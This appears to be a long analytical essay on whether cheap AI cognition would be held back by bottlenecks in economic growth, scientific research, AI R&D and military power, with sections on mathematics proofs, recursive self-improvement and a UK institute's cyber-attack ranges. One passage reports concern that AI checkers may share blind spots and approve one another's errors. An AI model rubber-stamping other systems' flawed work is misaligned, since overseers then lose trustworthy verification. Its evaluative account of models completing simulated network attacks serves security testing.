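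Some of the disagreement is about how soon AI will take over tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers. The post's own forecast is at least 30 per cent by then, based on earlier automation. Even 13 per cent would far exceed any rate the United States has sustained in peacetime, so weak links don't guarantee modest growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) nevertheless finds Jones's reasons for expecting modest growth strong. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

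### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, because organisations have to develop useful applications, change how they work and satisfy regulators. In their best-known precedent, electricity, factory owners gained little at first by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came around forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rearranged whole factories around small motors.

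The same total gain can look revolutionary or ordinary, depending on how quickly it arrives. If unlimited cognition multiplied output by 2.2 over five years, it would add about 17 percentage points to annual growth. Over forty years, the same gain would add about 2 percentage points.

AI will probably spread faster than electric motors did, since many firms can start using it through computers they already own. But a hospital with access to a model still has to reorganise its work. Fewer than a quarter of American firms reported any use of AI in August 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for the next few years, though weaker for systems that can do much of the reorganising themselves.

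### Verification as the scarce input

If intelligence becomes cheap, something else must limit production. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the limit will be people's capacity to check what AI has done and take responsibility for it. They therefore regard the debate about whether AI has reached human level as a distraction.

The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because people have limited time and may have to wait years to see whether a decision was right. People can judge a picture in seconds, which helps explain why image generators spread early. AI might write a pension fund's investment plan in minutes, but nobody can be sure for decades that it was sound.

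Catalini and colleagues are most worried about tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Firms have a reason to use AI for these tasks because they keep the savings while other people bear many of the losses from hidden errors. In the extreme case, which they call a "Hollow Economy", measured output grows rapidly but much of it isn't what anyone wanted. The supply of human checkers may also shrink. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so firms that automate this work stop training the people who would later supervise it.

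Checking is also cognitive work, so AI might be able to do it, but Catalini and colleagues argue that AI systems may share blind spots and approve one another's errors. The Remote Labor Index provides some support for this, because its automated judge was far too lenient with newer models. But that is evidence only about the AI judges of mid-2026, and some results are easy for machines to check. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof regardless of what the proof is for. Verification may therefore be a lasting bottleneck in fields where success is hard to define and a temporary one elsewhere.

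### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming offers an early test, because AI has already greatly increased one input, coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Activity also increased in a study by He and colleagues (2026), where the number of pull requests doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which another programmer usually reviews before the team accepts it.

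Weak links would produce this pattern. A release also requires someone to decide what the program should do, test it and fix what breaks, and a download requires a user who wants it. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each has twice as much to read when pull requests double.

However, these results don't determine the elasticity. Suppose coding activity rose to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times. In the two-input formula, this fits an elasticity of 0.5 if coding makes up 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and fits an elasticity of 1 equally well if coding makes up 25 per cent. Only the first value implies a ceiling on releases. Activity is also a poor measure of useful code, since an AI agent may write 500 lines where a careful programmer would write 50. And companies may need several years to reorganise testing and product design around AI-written code, just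 as factory owners needed years to reorganise around electric motors.

### Which elasticity would decide the matter?

The decisive number is the elasticity of substitution between the work AI can do and the work it can't, after the first has increased greatly and firms have had enough time to adjust. Nobody has measured it, so economists have used estimates for other pairs of inputs.

| Inputs compared | Elasticity | Why it doesn't settle the question |
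|---|---|---|
| Remote and in-person work around the pandemic | About 12 | The easiest jobs moved online, and government support kept output up |
| Food and other goods | 0.34–0.6 | An assumption about consumers in developing countries |
| Capital and labour | 0.4–0.5 | People and machines both do cognitive and physical tasks |
| Goods that industries buy from one another | Close to 0 | It concerns materials and parts, not kinds of work |

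Barnett produced the first figure and based his pessimistic case on the second. The reply to him criticises both and cites the very low estimates in the last row. The third figure comes from a 2025 study by Young that Jones and Tonetti cite. Most of these figures are below 1, which favours Jones's position, but the evidence is weak because none compares cognitive with physical work after a large change.

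Firms also have more options over ten years than over one. A furniture maker can't do much with a thousand extra designers this month if it has the same number of assemblers. Over a decade, the designers might design a chair that takes a quarter of the time to assemble, which would replace physical work with cognitive work. A useful estimate has to include such redesigns.

Economists could estimate the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and other inputs from how spending changes as AI gets cheaper. If cognitive work increased tenfold, its share of income would rise from 55 per cent to 79 per cent with an elasticity of 2, but fall to 11 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5. Economists would need to follow a fixed set of cognitive tasks and add what firms spend on AI to what they pay people. If they counted only AI companies' revenue, they might mistake the spread of AI to new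 tasks for a high elasticity.

The elasticity would stop mattering if machines could also do the physical work at a competitive cost. In Korinek and Suh's model, the point at which labour is no longer scarce depends on how many tasks machines can do and how much capital there is for each worker, not on the elasticity. If robots become cheaper as slowly as they have in the past, that point is many decades away. Until then, an AI that could do all cognitive work would have a limited effect on output if the elasticity is near 0.5. If such an AI quickly made robots much cheaper, physical work would not hold growth back for long.

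## Why might cognitive work be what limits science?

Forecasts of explosive growth usually assume that AI workers would produce inventions as well as goods. If research mostly consists of thinking, cheap cognitive work could speed it up even while physical work stayed scarce elsewhere in the economy. But researchers also wait for cells to grow, trials to finish and computers to run their experiments, and how long they wait varies greatly between fields.

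### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that relates the growth of knowledge to the effort people put into it. The simplest version is:

growth rate of knowledge = research productivity × number of researchers

If 1,000 researchers expand knowledge by 2 per cent a year and their productivity then halves, it takes 2,000 researchers to sustain the same growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity was falling in this way across many industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is the density of computer chips, which has doubled about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

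A fuller version, based on a 1995 model by Charles Jones, separates two reasons for falling productivity:

g = L^λ / A^β

In this equation, g is the growth rate of knowledge, L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of knowledge. If λ is below 1, extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. For g to stay constant, the numerator must grow as fast as the denominator, so knowledge grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, if the number of researchers grows 4 per cent a year, knowledge grows 2 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of knowledge gradually falls towards zero, but a growing supply of AI researchers could prevent this.

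Whether research is getting harder depends on what one measures. In *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, Equitable Growth asks why percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. Twenty doublings multiply chip density by about a million, so each researcher today adds far more transistors per chip than a researcher did in 1971. But economic growth is also measured as a percentage, so research productivity has fallen by the measure that matters for growth.

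The chip example is weaker evidence that thinking in particular is scarce. Bloom and his co-authors estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so spending on an expensive machine counts as many "researchers". The 18-fold rise shows that progress takes much more effort, but not how much of that effort a machine limited to thinking would replace.

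### Powerful AI and the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers how much such a machine would help. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do on a computer, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and can direct people or laboratory equipment but has no body. Its owner can run millions of copies, each of which thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI set.

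Amodei asks what economists would call a question about marginal returns: how much does more intelligence help if everything else stays the same? An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, he expects five things to limit what a very intelligent system can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them
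- complexity, because nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead
- people, including their laws, their habits and the rules for clinical trials
- physical laws

He nevertheless predicts that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them, often years later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes.

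This is reasonable evidence that insight was scarce, but it is easy to overrate in hindsight. Some of those 25 years were probably spent waiting for other tools, such as cheap gene sequencing. Amodei also calls his figures guesses, and his company sells AI.

### A ten-month project

Suppose a research project takes ten months, six for thinking and four for experiments, which can't overlap. If AI makes the thinking s times as fast, the project takes 6/s + 4 months. Even if the thinking takes no time, four months remain, so the project can run at most 2.5 times as fast. Most of that gain comes early, since thinking ten times as fast already makes the project 2.2 times as fast.

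The limit changes if better thinking also shortens the experiments. The table shows how many times as fast the whole project becomes.

| Speed of thinking | 4 months of experiments | 2 months | Half a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 times as fast | 2.2 | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| 100 times as fast | 2.5 | 4.9 | 17.9 |
| Instant | 2.5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

Better thinking can reduce the time researchers spend on experiments. A researcher who guesses better makes fewer failed attempts. A good prediction can sometimes replace a measurement, as AlphaFold's predictions often do for protein shapes that laboratories used to spend months determining. A more effective drug needs a smaller trial. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to tell whether there is any benefit. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely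 proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many.

None of this removes the wait entirely. To test a treatment meant to slow ageing, researchers have to wait to see whether people age more slowly, unless biologists find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

A field can also advance faster without any single project speeding up. A hundred AI scientists could run a hundred four-month experiments at once, provided they had a hundred sets of equipment. Amodei's forecast relies on such parallel work, but he doubts that even powerful AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments rarely all work the first time.

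### Mathematics

Mathematics has very few experiments to wait for, so faster thinking should help it more than almost any other science. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and much larger claims followed within six months.

Many of them come with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains that Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the problem everyone cares about.

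On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company wrote the whole result in Lean. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger result, in which a calm fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet published when they released the result.

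OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 6 October. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results among them. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and Head Topics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that authors have retracted some because of mistakes. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of mathematical progress. Outsiders have even less basis for judging OpenAI's later claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, because the company has given its 1,147-page proof to five physicists but has not published it.

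Mathematicians have checked the Riemann hypothesis most thoroughly. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the primes are spread. Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it, and published 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof and the wording of the statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its Prize* (2026). Several independent checking programs agreed, so the proof could only be wrong if they all had undetected bugs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

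The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Comparing that with the 167 years since Riemann posed the problem would exaggerate the speed-up, because Claude could draw on everything mathematicians had learned since then. Alpöge also chose the approach and tried it on a simpler problem before Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me". Still, people had worked on the problem for generations, and they didn't need new measurements to solve it. This is strong evidence that thinking was the scarce input.

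Understanding a proof now takes longer than producing it. Alpöge admits that he can't yet explain parts of his own proof, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's 265-page account for human readers is incomplete. Mathematicians wanted a proof largely for the new ideas it might contain, since they already believed the hypothesis and many had published results that assumed it. AI may also help people understand the proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that within five days, Anthropic staff working with Claude had cut the code to about 76,000 lines. But people still need an explanation of the code, and they can only read it at human speed.

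AI's success in mathematics may not extend to fields where answers are harder to check. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still be bad at planning a wedding.

### Biology

The evidence from biology is much thinner. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The *New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group had already done much of the thinking and the laboratory work, and the case doesn't show how much time the model saved.

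*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, run partly out of concern about biological misuse. Some of the 153 participants, who had little experience, could use language models, while the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the other group completed the main series of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the other group, but chance could also explain that difference.

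The trial suggests that good advice doesn't quickly replace practice at the bench. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from better ideas. It also used models from mid-2025, which had less knowledge and made more mistakes than those of late 2026. Nobody has published a comparable trial with newer models, or one that measures whether AI lets an experienced laboratory finish projects sooner.

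### AI research

AI research is unusual in that better AI can help produce still better AI. Engineers have long used better chips to design new ones, but they then had to build factories to make them. An AI company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once.

AI companies report that AI already does some of their research and development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of their figures. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, as did academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. Anthropic used its own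 models to rate this work, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

These shares don't show how much faster research has become. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated about four times. Yet Anthropic said it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model. Both can be true. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project runs only 1.6 times as fast. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is too uncertain to contradict the system card.

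### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the idea production function to AI research. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no staff, chips or data. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

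Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. The first number is λ/β from the earlier formula. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

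They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. This assumes that staff are now four times as productive as in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. With these numbers, an improvement from outside, such as one from new staff, leads to a second improvement a little over half as large, and so on. The effects gradually fade, adding up to about 2.3 times the original improvement.

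The estimate of 9 per cent could be too high or too low. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research. But 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the effect of each additional point seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

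Chan and colleagues also conclude that the threshold has not been reached, but they think newer systems are getting close. They put more weight on what would happen if AI did all of the research. In that case, progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1, and they cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields. If the return stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. It is far from certain that those conditions would hold, because we can't tell from data on past progress what happens when thinking grows much faster than everything else.

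### Experiments on computers

Computing for experiments is the input most likely to run short. AI researchers rarely know in advance whether a new training method will work, so they test it by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a company has only enough chips for 100 experiments a week, adding AI researchers won't let it run more.

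Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing, and got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model, labour and computing are good substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution is about zero, so extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing. Their data on wages and research computing were limited, and neither result is reliable enough to settle the matter.

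The answer depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. If they do, researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute and save the big runs for the best ones. If methods that help small models often fail in large ones, useful experiments need more compute with each generation. Better judgement would let researchers learn more from scarce experiments, and models show signs of developing it. When Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. The comparison tested choices about the next step in a project, which are easier than choosing which project to start.

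Time may limit progress even with plenty of chips. A large training run can take three months or more, so a company that trained each generation from scratch and used it to design the next could produce at most four a year. It could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model with shorter rounds of training.

Some tasks may also stay with people for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper, treats research tasks as complements, so work that only people can do limits total output. The paper distinguishes more efficient AI, which gets more work out of each chip, from more capable AI, which reduces the share of tasks that need a person. If the remaining tasks are few but essential, a company may gain more from making its AI more capable than from running many more copies of the same model.

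If AI research started to accelerate on its own, other sciences might not keep pace. Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration would probably be narrow, mostly in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming, mathematics and making training more efficient. A model could become far better at these without getting better at judging ambiguous laboratory results. The gap would shrink if AI researchers found a way for models to learn from much less data, because data is hardest to get in fields that depend on slow experiments.

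## Why might cognitive work be what limits military power?

AI that speeds up science and industry would eventually strengthen armed forces too. But Gubrud, who defined AGI partly by its use in military operations, thought a shortage of human intelligence limited those operations directly. One could test this claim by asking how much stronger a country would become if it could buy unlimited expert thinking but kept the same ships, shells and soldiers.

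### Six mainly cognitive tasks

Intelligence analysts use scattered evidence to work out what an enemy has and what it intends to do. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. AI that could do expert analysis at low cost could clear this backlog. It couldn't supply information that no sensor had recorded, and it would have to cope with enemies who plant false evidence.

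Planners turn a political aim into a schedule of movements and attacks. A headquarters usually has time to compare only a few plans, while AI could examine thousands for weaknesses. Even the best plan would depend on guesses about the enemy and on troops who could carry it out.

Researchers at the policy institute RAND expect militaries using AI to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objective and local units decide how to reach it, rather than have a single brilliant machine general direct everything. The researchers think the main constraint is information rather than brainpower, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. A unit at the front and its headquarters each know things that the other doesn't.

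Logistics staff get food, fuel and ammunition to the troops. AI could plan better routes and predict which parts will break, but somebody still has to move the cargo. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would probably rely on large, mostly unarmed ships with civilian crews, which are easy to spot and attack. Experts at RAND recommend considering small, cheap autonomous vessels instead. Software would then replace the crews, but shipyards would still have to build the vessels.

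Developing a new weapon takes engineers, whose work AI could do, and then prototypes, test ranges and factories. Sometimes better software alone makes existing hardware much more useful. NDU Press (2026), part of the US National Defense University, describes Ukrainian drones that stay locked on to a target without a radio link, so Russian jamming doesn't stop them.

Cyber operations come closest to pure cognitive work, because operators need little equipment besides computers. But they still need a way into the target and a government willing to risk retaliation.

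### Skill and production

The best-known case that skill matters in war is *Military Power* (2004), by the political scientist Stephen Biddle. He argued that since about 1900, firepower has been so deadly that troops who move in the open die, however good their equipment is. Successful armies spread out, use cover, advance in small units while other troops fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and hold reserves well behind the front. In March 1918, German infantry with very few tanks broke through British lines in France. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with more than 1,000 tanks and control of the air but couldn't break through a deep German defence. Biddle also found that common measures of material strength predict the winners of wars little better than a coin toss.

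Easy access to expertise may improve armies' skill less than one might expect, because manuals on these tactics have been available for decades. Many armies instead lack the training, the capable junior leaders or a government that trusts its officers to act independently. An AI adviser could design an excellent training programme, but soldiers would still need months of practice. Autonomous drones are a partial exception, because an army can copy software that uses cover well into every drone it owns.

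Biddle's main cases are battles, and industrial production matters more in long wars. In 1944, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together built about 163,000 aircraft, while Germany and Japan built about 68,000. German units often fought skilfully, but Germany couldn't replace its losses as fast as its enemies could.

The war in Ukraine has exposed a similar limit. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month. It aimed for 100,000 but had reached only about 40,000 three years later. The basic design is decades old, so nobody had to invent anything. The army needed forges, explosives plants and contracts long enough to persuade firms to invest. AI might have helped to plan the factories, but the army would still have needed them.

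### Which contests would AI tilt?

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND break warfare down into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. RAND had raised the general question in a 2025 paper, *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?*

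They expect AI to favour quantity, and explain why with Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War:

fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

ScienceBlog gives the example of 300 autonomous jets, each able to destroy nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost, against 950 simpler drones. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that ratio, if each jet cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about a third less than the 300 jets.

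The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. If aircraft could only fight one against one, a force's strength would be proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and 950 drones would lose badly. Winning would take more than 2,700. But if Burdette and his colleagues are right about quantity, cheap cognitive work would make factories more important. Software would replace pilots, who take years to train, and the side that could build more aircraft would have the advantage.

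AI will make it easier to find enemy forces by combining data from many sensors. But it can also help to hide them by coordinating decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. Burdette and his colleagues call a system that does this a "fog of war machine". One of their arguments is that combining sensor data is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This argument is weak, because approximate methods often work well on such problems. Their stronger argument is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have.

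In cyber operations, they expect AI to help defenders in the long term, though attackers will always be able to get into some networks. Defenders have to protect millions of lines of code, in which an attacker needs to find only one flaw. AI could reduce this disadvantage by removing flaws before anyone uses the software. But AI systems also give attackers new targets. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, warns that attacks on military AI could undermine strategic stability as commanders come to depend on it.

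### What the cyber tests measured

Cyber operations provide the best evidence that cognitive work limits a military task. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that theorists expected: attackers can't confidently predict what an attack will do, secrecy rules hinder them, and they don't have enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He considers the shortage of experts the most important reason, and expects AI to relieve it more than the other two.

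The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can do such experts' work. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises, which involve looking for weaknesses in a target system. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

Those exercises are separate puzzles. To test a whole operation, the institute built a cyber range, a simulated network where models can practise safely. Its scenario "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours, while an earlier estimate was 14 hours.

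Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average. In May, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts, the increase could easily be due to chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete the institute's other range, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

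The number of steps completed can make an unfinished attack look closer to success than it is. Before Mythos, the best single run had completed 22 of the 32 steps, but the institute estimated that these made up only about 6 of the 14 hours of human work, because the later steps took longer.

The range was also easier than a real target because it had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute stresses in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* that the testers directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can do much of an attacker's technical work on a weakly defended network. They don't establish that it could break into a military network whose owners were watching, or that the damage would achieve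 a political aim.

Progress has still been fast. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute doesn't yet know whether their results reflect a new trend or a single jump.

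Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This similarity matters more for the balance of power than whether Anthropic exaggerated, because a country can't keep a lead for long if several companies have similar models. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says he thinks the first country to use AI in cyber operations would gain a "significant but perishable" advantage. It could repair its own software before rivals learned to attack it, but the rivals would eventually catch up.

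### Could one country gain a decisive advantage?

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. His testimony for RAND named five problems:

- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back
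- a broader shift in the balance of power
- help for non-experts who want to build dangerous weapons
- AI systems that act as independent powers
- instability as countries race to be first

A wonder weapon produced by AGI would most benefit the country that invented it, but a broader shift in the military balance would favor the country that used AGI best. Mitre notes that in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first. RAND researchers agree in *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). They expect most discoveries to come from private firms and universities and to reach rivals quickly, so the US government would have only a short time to turn each one into a military capability.

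Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of even a year or two could be decisive. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with much better technology defeated the Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers. Biddle concluded that the technology was so effective in that war partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as leaving tanks in badly prepared positions. If he is right, the war is a poor guide to what a technological lead would achieve against a well-trained enemy.

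Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang also think superintelligence could be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects to stop it gaining such a lead. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and, as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains, consider it the way to avoid dangerous escalation. For this to work, governments would have to know how close a rival was to superintelligence. People disagree about whether publicly available models are AGI, so a government would find it even harder to judge a secret one.

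Both arguments are about AI far beyond the point where it could do most paid cognitive work. They also hold only if a country could turn new designs into working weapons before its rivals reacted.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that any lead would be decisive. Deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI probably won't remove this capability. To remove it, they told 80,000 Hours, an attacker would have to destroy all the other side's weapons, disable the networks that command them, or shoot down the surviving missiles.

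Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but seawater would still limit what those sensors can detect. Missile launchers on trucks are easier to find because AI is good at searching images, but their owners could respond with cheap measures such as decoys or netting over roads.

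The attacker would also need near-perfect success, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If it had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 submarines and launchers, it would destroy all of them only 37 per cent of the time. The true odds might be better, because a sensor that reliably found one submarine might find the others too. But the attacker couldn't rehearse the whole strike, so its leaders would have to trust an untested system with their country's survival.

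Command networks are more vulnerable to cyberattack, and Winter-Levy considers this the most uncertain part of the argument. Yet some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters that may order retaliation if the government is destroyed. According to Winter-Levy, the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

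Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

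He compares what each side pays. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender is at a disadvantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, stopping a missile would cost a tenth as much as the missile itself. But that would require a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's price, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

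Even a tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic given Pimpale's own evidence. He finds that research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two space-launch companies. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall two- to threefold. He responds that many bought components are expensive mainly because of design and testing, so their prices would fall too. This is plausible for some parts, but launching thousands of satellites would still take years, and rivals would see it happening.

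Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore have the stronger case as long as rivals have time to respond. Lalwani accepts that extremely rapid AI progress could change the conclusion. The danger could also begin before anyone had a working system. Pimpale expects governments that fear for their deterrent to build more weapons and plan to launch them sooner after a warning, which would make an accidental war more likely.

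### Which tasks are short of cognition?

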